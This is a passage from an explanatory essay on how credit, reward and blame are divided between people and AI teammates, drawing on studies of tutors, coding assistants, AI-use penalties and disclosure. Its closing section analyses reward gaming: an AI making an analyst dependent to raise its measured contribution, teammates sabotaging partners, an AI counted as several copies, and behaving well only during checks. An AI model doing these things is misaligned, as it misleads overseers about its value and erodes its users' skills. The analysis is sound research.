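so a student who goes from 40% to 55% earns the tutor 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25.

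A small tutor trained with only this reward gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, even though hiding the tutor's words was meant to make that pointless. The simulated student gained about as much from copying a solution into its own turns as from working it out, so the reward did not discourage giving away answers. Macina and colleagues therefore also penalized any conversation in which the tutor gave away the solution or said something false. This cut the share of conversations with a giveaway to 31%, while the average gain hardly changed, from 0.23 to 0.25. They trained each version only once.

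The largest AI tutor learned to ask students more than twice as often to justify their steps. It also stopped asking them to work independently, because a reward for human gain can encourage only gains that are measured before the reward is given, and the benefits of independent work come after the conversation ends.

*StudentSim* (2026) describes a similar reward for a chess tutor, based mainly on whether a simulated student picks a better move after reading the tutor's advice. In a study with people, this tutor did better than both a tutor without reinforcement learning and one that had trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. Such results are still unusual. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found that AI tutors can improve people's learning under some conditions, but found little evidence on whether the learning lasts or transfers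 to new problems.

### Keeping a person's options open

Measuring what a person gains requires knowing what they want. Empowerment avoids this requirement by measuring how much a person's actions affect what happens next. In its original form, it is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the resulting situation, where mutual information is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A person with eight possible actions has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment if each action reliably leads to a different outcome, and zero if all eight lead to the same outcome. An AI that unlocks doors raises a person's empowerment without knowing which room they want to enter.

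*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often start well but continue into parts of the program where they have to guess what the programmer wants. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the predictable parts and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make.

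The method cuts an existing program at a random point and has a language model estimate the probability of each token that follows. It multiplies these probabilities and stops before the product falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.30. The running product is 0.97, 0.93, 0.88 and then 0.27, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

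The method is linked to empowerment because a completely predictable choice can't carry any information about the future. But an unpredictable choice may not matter either. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to the program. So the method is good at finding text that isn't worth a programmer's time, but it can't identify which of the remaining choices are important. It also doesn't reward the assistant for helping anyone. The assistant only learns to imitate the selected passages, which came from programs written by another AI.

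Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant on 554 competition problems, with a language model simulating the programmer. They tried six pairings of assistant and simulated programmer, and the table shows the results for one of them.

| Assistant | Suggestions accepted | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained to stop at decision points | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Untrained | 29.7% | 17.0% |
| Untrained, limited to 10 tokens | 53.7% | 15.6% |
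| Trained to write the next 20 tokens | 16.5% | 9.7% |

The assistant that stopped at decision points solved the most problems in all six pairings. The third row shows the risk of rewarding visible activity, since the assistant with the most accepted suggestions solved only about half as many problems as the best one. Ellis and colleagues don't give a score for the simulated programmer working alone, so we can't use these figures to calculate the human's gain.

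In the study with people, 18 programmers each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone and then with each of two assistants in random order. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which. One was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens, and the other had learned to stop at decision points. Ellis and colleagues lowered the threshold from about 0.8 in the simulations to about 0.06 here because people in a pilot had preferred the lower value. As a result, the trained assistant wrote much more before stopping than it had in the simulations.

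Fourteen of the 18 people said they would rather use the assistant that stopped. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. These results measure how pleasant and accurate the assistant was. The study didn't compare how well people solved the problems, so it is weaker evidence of human gain than the Honor of Kings experiment.

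### When the team does worse

One objection is that an employer wants good results. The city needs a sound decision about buses and may not care whether the analyst enjoyed the work or had enough choices along the way.

One reply is that the employer can set the balance between personal and team goals. Gao and colleagues added a switch that lets the agent help with personal goals only when it estimates that the team's chance of winning is above a chosen level. Raising that level led to more wins and lower personal scores. A city could similarly have the AI teach the analyst when there is plenty of time and write the chapter itself the night before a deadline.

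Another reply is that people don't necessarily want the teammate that scores highest. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play with various AI agents in Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players can't see their own cards and depend on a limited number of hints from each other. The team's final score only weakly predicted which agents people liked, and some measures of how varied or sensible an agent's moves were were better predictors. If people avoid a high-scoring AI because they dislike working with it, the employer loses the benefit of its skill.

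This second reply is a better argument for making AI teammates pleasant than for rewarding them for what their human partners gain. People may like an AI that does everything for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that training for short-term satisfaction could encourage behavior that undermines people's control over their own lives. Neither reply does much for bus passengers, who have to live with the decision and get nothing from the analyst's improvement.

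### Whose gain counts

An AI that works for one person can also directly disadvantage other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for one manager. This makes it harder for the rest of the office to meet, even though nobody intended any harm.

They measured this effect in simulations with no human participants. A user, a bystander and an AI assistant shared a grid of 25 squares containing walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach their own goals. They trained the assistant either to maximize the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment with this assistant than with one that acted at random. They used 100 random layouts for each level of ability.

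| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses when it maximizes the user's empowerment | Bystander loses when it infers the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stood on the bystander's goal. In others it left the bystander trapped in a corner, since freeing them did not help the user. The last row shows the largest difference between the two rewards. The researchers suspect that the assistant inferring the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the assistant maximizing empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone.

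One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals. Someone also has to decide how much each person counts, and the assistant has to know what every bystander can do.

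A plain sum also lets a large gain for one person outweigh a serious loss for another. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula that limits such trades. They also replace the usual measure of empowerment with one that counts the goals a person could reach, given how people actually behave. In a simple case, a person who can reliably reach any of k goals adds 1/k to a total that the AI tries to keep low. If the user and the bystander can each reach 8 goals, the total is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. If the AI's help leaves the bystander with only 4, the bystander alone adds 1/4, so no number of extra options for the user can make up for the loss. The proposal is theoretical, and experiments are left for later work.

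### A baseline that goes out of date

A frozen baseline describes a person as they were before they started working with the AI. The human model in the Honor of Kings training never changed, so its baseline couldn't go out of date, but an analyst does change. Suppose that the analyst, working alone, could write a report worth 50 points when the city bought the AI and one worth 65 two years later. Measured against the old baseline, the AI would get credit for 15 points that may have come from the analyst's ordinary experience.

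The analyst could also get worse. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, let some of them use an AI that already had the solutions, and then took the AI away. On the last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57%, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. Part of that gap may be an artifact, because people who were bad at fractions could pass the researchers' screening by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, the researchers screened people beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who had mostly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain the difference.

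Other experiments found smaller effects or none. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people who had used an AI scored 0.62 when they later worked without it, compared with 0.65 for people who had never had it, a difference that wasn't significant. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that players helped by an AI ended a board game with 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for players without one, but had no reliable advantage in later games without help. None of these experiments followed people through months of work, though a city would probably keep the same baseline for that long.

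An outdated baseline can mislead training when the method counts only positive gains. Once the analyst regularly beats the old baseline, the method records a gain whatever the AI does, even if it does nothing. The city could remeasure the baseline every few months, but then, unlike with a frozen baseline, the AI could earn more credit if the analyst's skills declined.

The city could also include the analyst's unaided work in the goal, as Macina and colleagues did when they tested students without the tutor's words. The analyst would occasionally write a report without the AI, and its quality would count toward the AI's reward. The AI would then get less credit if the analyst lost skill. The drawback is that those reports would lack the AI's help.

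## Leaving credit and responsibility with people

The city could avoid measuring the AI's contribution by giving the analyst all the credit for the bus report. This approach treats the AI as equipment, like a spreadsheet, so whoever uses it gets the praise if the report is good and the blame if it is wrong.

The argument is that the city can't pay, shame or dismiss an AI, so praising it motivates nobody and blaming it holds nobody accountable. If the report had left out the charging cost and the manager had accepted "the AI missed it" as an explanation, nobody would have had a reason to check the next report more carefully.

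Leaving credit and responsibility with people applies only to pay and reputation. An engineer can still reward the AI for good drafts during training, since that takes nothing from the analyst. The city can also hold the company that sells the AI responsible by canceling its contract. But a company with thousands of clients would hardly notice one missing figure, while the analyst could have found it in an afternoon.

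Scholarly journals already follow a rule of this kind. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells journals not to list a chatbot as an author, because it can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy and originality. Researchers instead disclose the AI's help and remain responsible for the whole paper. Northeastern Global News reports that the journal *Nature* asked researchers in 2023 to include this disclosure in the methods or acknowledgments section. The publishers Wiley and Elsevier have made similar requests, and sometimes ask for the prompts as well.

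### Naming one responsible person

*Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) uses a model of an all-human team to explain why a manager who holds the whole team responsible can end up holding nobody responsible.

The project in their model succeeds only if at least two members contribute. The manager promises each member a reward, such as support for a promotion, and sees only whether the project succeeded. Members get a chance to take charge one at a time, in random order. Whoever takes charge contributes first and asks the others to help. They agree, because refusing a committed colleague is unpleasant.

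The obstacle to success in the model is that the manager dislikes punishing people who weren't really responsible for a failure. A person is really responsible if their choice caused the failure and others could have expected them to prevent it. At most one member can be really responsible, because once somebody's choice has made success impossible, nobody can expect a later member to rescue the project.

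Let b be the reward, κ the manager's discomfort at withholding it from an innocent person, and P the probability that a particular member was responsible. Withholding the reward saves b and costs κ(1 − P) on average, so the manager does it only if

P > 1 − b/κ

With b = 10 and κ = 25, the manager has to be more than 60% sure that an analyst is responsible for a failure before withholding that analyst's bonus. If three analysts share responsibility equally, the manager can't be more than a third sure about any of them, and so pays all three even after a failure. Because the analysts know this in advance, none of them takes charge. Li and Schnedler call this reputation free riding. It occurs even though the members can coordinate easily and the manager has plenty of money for rewards. Holmström's solution of withholding everyone's bonus after a failure doesn't help, because this manager would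 refuse to carry it out.

Now suppose the manager names one analyst as responsible, and the organization's rules protect the other two from any penalty. The protected analysts have no reason to take charge, but they still help when asked. If the project fails, everyone knows that the named analyst didn't act. The manager can then punish that analyst without worrying about punishing the wrong person, and the analyst, who expects this, takes charge. Without the protection, the manager could punish any of the three, would again have to guess who was at fault, and so would punish nobody.

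A team of one analyst and one AI doesn't need such an announcement, because the AI has no promotion to lose and so is protected automatically. Li and Schnedler also prove that if only one member can get the others to contribute, and the manager can punish that member, then that member is responsible whatever the manager declares. The analyst is in this position because the AI helps whenever asked and doesn't start reports by itself. Adding an AI to one analyst therefore shouldn't cause reputation free riding, but adding a second analyst could.

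The model also assumes that a project always succeeds when members contribute enough, which isn't true of a mixed team. An AI can do everything the analyst asked and still invent a maintenance figure, so the manager can't tell from a bad report whether the analyst was careless or unlucky. Li and Schnedler note that when luck matters, naming one person works only if results don't vary too much and the manager is willing to punish an innocent person occasionally. The less reliable the AI is, the harder it is to motivate the analyst without sometimes punishing them unfairly.

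### When outsiders divide the credit afterwards

The manager Li and Schnedler describe sets the reward in advance. Reputation is different because other people decide who deserves it after seeing the result. *Regulating Spillovers in Teamwork* (Ozerturk and Yildirim, 2024) analyzes this for two people whose efforts nobody else can see.

The members make efforts x₁ and x₂. Effort costs a member x²/(2a), where a is that member's ability, so the same effort costs an abler person less. Each member's effort also improves the other's work at a rate β between 0 and 1, the spillover rate. The chance of success is (1 + β)(x₁ + x₂). After a success, outsiders credit the first member with

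q₁ = (x₁ + βx₂) / [(1 + β)(x₁ + x₂)]

and the second with the rest. They can't see the efforts, so they infer them from the members' known abilities, and in equilibrium they infer correctly. An extra unit of effort raises the chance of success by 1 + β, and a member gets a share q of the benefit. Each member therefore works until effort reaches

x = (1 + β) × q × a

A planner who could fix the credit beforehand would divide it in proportion to ability, so a member three times as able as the other would get 75%. The table shows the share outsiders would actually give that member, calculated from Ozerturk and Yildirim's formulas with abilities of 0.3 and 0.1.

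| Spillover rate | Abler member's credit | Best credit for the team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 87% | 75% |
| 0.23 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 61% | 75% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 75% |

When spillovers are small, outsiders credit whoever they think worked harder. The more able member gets nearly all the credit, and the other makes almost no effort. When spillovers are large, each person's effort shows up in the other's work, so the credit approaches an equal split and the more able member does too little. Above a spillover rate of 0.5, the more able member is worse off than the teammate after accounting for the extra effort. Ozerturk and Yildirim conclude that an organization may want to limit how much its members help each other, even when helping is free. They also show that a less able person who owns a project will invite a more able partner only if spillovers are large enough, because otherwise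 the partner would get most of the credit.

If an AI replaces one of these people, the best division gives the analyst 100% of the credit at every spillover rate. The AI's effort doesn't depend on its credit, so the planner only has to consider the analyst's effort. The best effort for the analyst is (1 + β) × a, and the formula above gives that effort only when q = 1. If outsiders gave the AI 40% of the credit, the analyst's effort would be 40% below the best level. Ozerturk and Yildirim don't make this argument, since their model is about people, but it follows from their formulas and is probably the clearest case for leaving credit with people.

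It depends on two more of their assumptions, though. One is that outsiders already know how able everyone is. Real managers also use credit to judge ability, so an analyst who gets full credit for a report that the AI mostly wrote may be promoted to a job they can't do. The other is that efforts add up, so the AI's work never makes the analyst's unnecessary. If the AI could write an acceptable report alone, the analyst could get all the credit for forwarding it.

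Treating the AI as equipment also affects the pay of its human teammates. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models a firm that pays a fixed cost for an AI and pays its workers only if the project succeeds. In this model, when workers act one after another, replacing one of them with an AI changes the incentives of the rest and what the firm has to pay them.

### The AI penalty

People usually give someone less credit for work done with AI. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants decided how much to pay workers and consistently paid less to those who had used AI. An earlier version, *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), found the same in 11 studies with 3,846 participants.

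Kim and colleagues varied the task, the worker's employment status, the form and timing of pay, and how participants chose an amount. The penalty remained, and lower perceived quality didn't explain it. Most of the decisions were hypothetical, but the penalty also appeared when participants set real payments for gig workers.

Participants thought that workers who used AI had put in less effort and had less agency, and both beliefs help explain the reductions. Kim and colleagues define agency as how far a person is the source of the core intellectual or creative contribution. An analyst who decides which depots to compare and lets the AI write up the answer has more agency than one who asks the AI what to compare. Workers who kept creative control of the core task recovered most of the lost pay. Employment contracts that ruled out pay cuts also reduced the penalty.

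These studies compare people who used AI with people who didn't, so part of the penalty could be for having had help at all. In *Can ChatGPT be an author?* (2024), participants gave a human author less credit for a text the more help the author had received, and it didn't matter whether the help came from a person or an AI. But they thought a human assistant deserved more authorship and more responsibility than an AI that had given the same help.

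*Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025) found a similar gap in a survey of 155 knowledge workers, who gave an AI partner less credit than a human partner for equivalent contributions to a piece of writing. The workers also considered the type and amount of the contribution, and whether the partner had made it without being asked.

If the analyst gets less credit because the AI helped, and the AI gets less than a colleague would have in the same workplace, some of the credit for the team's result goes to nobody. No study has measured both effects for one result, so it is hard to say how much credit is lost. The argument from Ozerturk and Yildirim's formulas implies that all of that lost credit weakens the analyst's incentive.

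The penalty extends beyond pay. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes four preregistered experiments that Jessica Reif and colleagues at Duke University ran with more than 4,400 participants. People expected others to think less of them for using AI, and others did judge AI users less competent and less motivated. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people read advertisements for invented family doctors. They rated doctors who mentioned using AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who claimed never to use it, and were less willing to book an appointment with the doctors who used AI.

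A study led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found the largest difference. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* that supervisors had to decide whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI but without judging the report itself. They trusted 68% of employees who hadn't used AI and 24% of those who had. A supervisor who could read the report would have more information, so the gap may well be smaller in a real office.

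### What workers give up to avoid it

Most of this evidence comes from people judging strangers in invented situations. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether real workers act differently when someone can see how much they rely on AI. Almog hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, to sort images into categories. Workers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The job paid $10, and an HR specialist's ratings helped determine which 30% of the workers would be invited to repeat it for $20.

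For some workers, chosen at random, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew that the specialist had instructions to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so they had no good reason to hide the AI's help.

| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees reliance on AI |
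| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers switched to the AI's recommendation | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They took less of the AI's good advice, made more mistakes, and didn't get better at choosing when to follow it. Almog told a third group of workers that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform, but this made no difference.

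To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose which strength their public feedback would emphasize. The share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal how much they had used the AI. They seemed to worry more about looking unsure of themselves than about looking lazy.

Their fear was reasonable. Almog later had returning workers rate each other and based the raters' pay only on their eventual partner's accuracy. The raters still marked people down for using the AI, and accepting three more recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. The raters were therefore giving up some of their own expected pay to punish a habit that improved accuracy.

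These workers did a simple task with a right answer, using an AI they hadn't trained. An analyst's manager can more easily be suspicious, because nobody can tell on the day the bus report arrives whether it is right.

### Blame goes to the person

The workers in these studies lost credit because an AI had helped them, but blame doesn't shift to the AI in the same way. The four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* used invented stories about a bank's loan-processing team making a harmful mistake. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between a human team member and a teammate, either an AI or another person. Some participants imagined being the human member, and others judged from outside.

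| Mistake | Who judged | Human's share beside an AI | Human's share beside a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | Team member | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified client finances (study 2) | Outsider | About 65 | 51.4 |
| Filing error (study 2) | Outsider | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans that clients couldn't afford (study 3) | Team member | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Outsider | 64.1 | 55.1 |
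| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Team member | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human's share of the responsibility rose by 7 to 14 points when the teammate was an AI, but participants in the first study still assigned slightly more than half to the AI. People who imagined themselves in the team may have been more reluctant to leave blame with a machine than eager to accept it themselves.

The researchers propose that perceived autonomy explains the effect. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to act differently, and in the second study this accounted for about 44% of the difference. The severity of the mistake didn't matter, and neither a threat to people's self-worth nor beliefs about the AI's mind explained the effect. The researchers measured perceived autonomy instead of changing it, so this explanation is less certain than the effect itself. They also didn't preregister the studies, and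 every story was about the same kind of bank team.

An experiment in which people actually worked with AI seems at first to show the opposite. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) analyzed 26 people playing a naval battle game. Each player commanded five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defense, and another how many for attack. Players had 30 seconds for each decision, and a game lasted up to seven minutes.

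Players changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one, but they often changed the wrong thing. They had trouble working out which decisions had caused the loss and tended to blame one of the two advisers. Parakh and Feigh inferred this from how players changed their use of each adviser's recommendations.

The findings don't conflict, because the participants were making different judgments. Participants in the bank studies decided how much a person was morally to blame compared with an AI. Players in the naval game had to work out whose advice to follow next time. A commander can accept responsibility for losing a battle and still distrust the attack adviser afterwards. Similarly, if one AI read the tenders for the bus report and another wrote the drafts, the manager would blame the analyst for a wrong figure, and the analyst might stop using the drafting AI even if the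 reading AI had made the mistake.

Holding the analyst responsible for an error gives them a reason to look for its cause, but not the information needed to find it. Some workers already feel that they carry the responsibility without getting the credit. In The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, an IT developer in India complained, "The praise goes to AI, but going through its content is our responsibility."

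### The reward for hiding it

The analyst loses credit by using the AI openly and still gets the blame if it makes a mistake, so the obvious response is to use it without saying so.

Suppose the analyst's raise depends on how much of the report's value the manager credits to the analyst. The report is worth 100 with the AI and 50 without it. Let d be the share of the credit the manager takes away from an analyst who admits using AI. Let p be the chance that the manager discovers hidden use, in which case the analyst loses all the credit.

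| What the analyst does | Average credit | With d = 40% and p = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works without the AI | 50 | 50 |
| Uses the AI and discloses it | 100 × (1 − d) | 60 |
| Uses the AI and hides it | 100 × (1 − p) | 90 |

Hiding beats disclosing whenever p is smaller than d. If d rises above 50%, an analyst who refuses to hide anything does best by not using the AI, and the city gets a report worth half as much. Almog's workers reacted similarly when they couldn't hide their reliance on AI. According to The Next Web, an Adidas engineering executive said that engineers who were required to label AI-assisted work also stopped using AI, because they didn't want a label on their best work.

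In creative work, silence about AI use doesn't seem to have become suspicious. It could in principle, because if readers assumed that anyone who said nothing had used AI, people who had worked without it would say so, and only AI users would stay silent. SmarterArticles' *Confess and Pay* (2026) describes a study by Joel Carnevale and two colleagues in which disclosing AI use damaged a composer's reputation, whether the composer had won an Academy Award or was a first-year student. Composers who explicitly denied using AI did no better than those who said nothing. As long as that is true, AI users can avoid the damage by not disclosing their use.

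Nearly a third of AI users hide their use, according to TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’*. Any such figure is probably too low, because people underreport using AI even in university surveys where little is at stake, as Almog notes. USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?* describes research in which mistrust of an organization discouraged its workers from being open.

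Hiding the use of AI also undermines the case for leaving responsibility with people. A manager who doesn't know that an AI drafted a report's chapter on maintenance won't know which figures need checking. Colleagues can't warn each other about an AI's typical mistakes if nobody admits to using it.

### Detailed contribution statements

The usual proposal is to replace "I used AI" with a statement of who did what. For the bus report, it might read, "The analyst chose the questions, rejected two drafts and found the missing charging cost. The AI read the tenders and drafted most chapters." Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers behind the AI penalty studies, told The Next Web that when a disclosure lacks details, managers seem to assume the AI did the part that mattered. A statement like this corrects that assumption and gives the manager the evidence of agency that restored most of the pay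 in Kim and colleagues' studies.

IBM has built a toolkit for writing such statements, in which users report how much an AI generated and what a person checked. IBM modeled it on the way scientific papers list each author's contributions. *CreditMap* proposes a more detailed record of contributions, kept as the work happens. It tests several kinds of record using 250 questions with known answers about who had contributed what.

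| Record | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Full log of contributions | 94% |
| Roles and a timeline | 72% |
| Roles only | 68% |
| CRediT, the standard list of author roles in science | 18% |
| A yes-or-no statement that AI was used | 0% |

The result in the bottom row was almost certain in advance, since "yes" can't answer a question about who chose a method. The comparison shows how much information each format can hold, but not whether managers would use that information fairly. *CreditMap* also reports that reviewers thought credit was fairer with the full log, but those reviewers were language models, so this shows nothing about how people would react.

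A log can't capture everything that matters either. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) points out that most tracing methods examine the finished text, but an AI can also influence what a person sets out to write, so it traces that influence through the conversation. According to the summary of its results in *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), the AI had little effect on the overall direction but more on detailed requirements and small decisions, and users didn't always notice. People who write a statement from memory can also get it wrong, since users misremember what they made with AI and what they made without it, according to *The AI Memory Gap* (2025).

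If managers pay for agency, the analyst also has a reason to claim to have framed every question, including those the AI suggested. A log makes that harder, but it also shows how much the analyst relied on the AI, and that visibility led Almog's workers to follow good advice less often. The best statement would probably show the analyst's decisions without counting how often the AI was right.

*When No One Owns the Judgment* argues that no record can determine whether the AI's help should reduce a person's credit, or who is responsible if the help causes harm, because those questions depend on the workplace's norms. Even with a complete and honest log, the manager would still have to choose a rule for dividing the surplus of 20 in the bus report.

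### Performance reviews in late 2026

Employers are now choosing such rules, often in annual reviews. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reports on a survey of 200 directors and senior managers in Singapore, which Nielsen Media Research carried out for the software company monday.com. Of the respondents, 63% found it harder than before to judge an employee's original contribution, and 87% had already changed how they evaluate staff. Among those who had done so, 79% gave more weight to how well people prompt an AI, 75% to how often they use it, and 63% to critical thinking.

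This survey deserves little weight. monday.com sells software for organizing work, and its regional vice-president used the results to recommend making work easier to trace. The managers were also describing their own practices, and may have said what they thought a modern firm should do rather than what they did. But there is independent support for one of the recommendations, that each piece of work, and each AI agent involved in it, should have one accountable person. Li and Schnedler's model gives a reason for this, provided that colleagues who aren't accountable are safe from punishment.

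The evidence about rewarding people for how often they use AI is much better. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Many employees who had never used the assistant began to. But the number of queries per person clustered at the threshold, and 31% of all queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. This resembles the tool spam that developers worry about in AI agents.

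The company later lowered the target to 100, in some branches earlier than in others, which allowed Gong and colleagues to estimate the effect. The number of queries fell by 30%, and repeated or irrelevant ones made up about 90% of the fall. The number of useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, so the higher target had apparently reduced sales while employees typed questions they didn't need answered.

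## Whether an AI can raise its credit without helping the team

A credit rule that measures the AI's contribution correctly when the city adopts it can still encourage the wrong behavior a year later. Once the AI is rewarded by that measure, training reinforces any behavior that raises it, including behavior that doesn't help the report. Activity counts are the easiest to inflate, as Moonshot found with its bonus for opening sub-agents, and team rewards are the hardest. Rules that compare the result with and without a member depend on a figure for the result without that member, and the AI may be able to influence that figure.

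### Making the analyst dependent

Suppose the AI stops explaining its drafts and keeps its notes on the depots in a form the analyst can't follow. After a year, the analyst has lost track of the details and, working alone, could produce a report worth only 20, down from 50. The analyst also misses more of the AI's mistakes, so the joint report is worth 95 instead of 100. The AI alone could still produce a report worth 30.

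| Credit rule | AI's credit before | AI's credit after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team reward | 100 | 95 |
| Difference reward, baseline remeasured | 50 | 75 |
| Difference reward, baseline frozen at 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Shapley value | 40 | 52.5 |

The AI's difference reward rises to 95 − 20 = 75. Its Shapley value averages that 75 with the 30 it would produce alone, which gives 52.5, while the analyst's Shapley value falls from 60 to 42.5. These numbers are correct. The city does need the AI more than it did, and the difference reward measures that need accurately. If the city keeps remeasuring the baseline, the AI's difference reward rises whenever the analyst's solo work loses more value than the joint report does, as a reward for human gain would.

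This is consistent with the proof that anything that raises an AI's difference reward raises the team's score by the same amount. The proof compares two ways of writing the same report, when what the analyst could do alone is already fixed. Over two reports, the AI's behavior during the first can change what the analyst could do alone on the second.

| | Difference reward, report 1 | Difference reward, report 2 | Total reward | Total value of reports |
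| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI explains its work | 100 − 50 | 100 − 50 | 100 | 200 |
| AI doesn't explain | 100 − 50 | 95 − 20 | 125 | 195 |

Training on one report at a time removes this incentive, because the reward for the second report doesn't affect what the AI learns from the first. It also removes any reward for teaching the analyst something useful for the next report. The supplier could bring the problem back by trying several versions of the AI for a year and keeping the one with the highest measured contribution.

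A better solution is to subtract what the analyst would have produced if the AI had never arrived. With 50 subtracted for each report, the AI that explains its work earns 100 in total and the other earns 95. A frozen baseline does this until it goes out of date. The city could keep the baseline current by measuring analysts who have never worked with the AI, since the AI can't affect their skills. Those analysts may differ from the one on the team, so the estimate would be noisier.

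There is evidence that trained agents respond to this kind of incentive, though only from teams without people. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) aimed to train an agent to cooperate with strangers in a cooking game and a foraging game. The teammates it practiced with were rewarded for the difference between the team score they could achieve with their ideal partner and the one they achieved with the agent. A teammate can widen this gap by having an unusual but learnable style, which makes for good practice, or by ruining the game whenever it plays with the agent. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier methods with similar rewards often produced teammates that kept their partners' scores as low as possible.

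One remedy is to add λ times the teammate's score with its ideal partner to its reward. Wang and colleagues prove that this score must then be at least

λ/(λ + 1) × best score + 1/(λ + 1) × worst score

so with λ = 4, a best score of 100 and a worst of 0, the teammate has to be capable of at least 80. But this guarantee covers only games played from the start with the ideal partner. A teammate can meet it and still be useless in situations that arise only with the agent. They therefore apply the requirement to every situation that comes up in training. An annual check that the AI explains its work would leave a similar gap if the AI could explain well during the check and badly the rest of the year.

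*ROTATE* made its incentive adversarial on purpose. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes the simplest form of this incentive, a cooperative game in which one agent's training reward is its partner's loss. That agent picks the move that gives the partner −1 whatever the partner does. A remeasured baseline accidentally rewards an AI for an analyst's poor solo work, which no engineer would set out to do.

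### One AI counted as several

An AI can also gain credit by appearing as more than one member. Suppose the analyst and the AI could each have written the whole report, worth 100, alone. Their Shapley values are 50 each. If the AI runs as two identical agents and the manager counts both, there are three members who could each have written it, so each gets 33.3. The AI's total rises to 66.7, although the report is the same.

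| Copies of the AI | AI's total Shapley value | AI's total Banzhaf value | AI's total difference reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 1.8 | 0 |

A member's Banzhaf value is the average amount it adds to every possible group of the other members, with each group weighted equally. With two copies and an analyst, each copy could join four groups (nobody, the analyst, the other copy, or both). It adds 100 to the empty group and nothing to the other three, so its value is 25.

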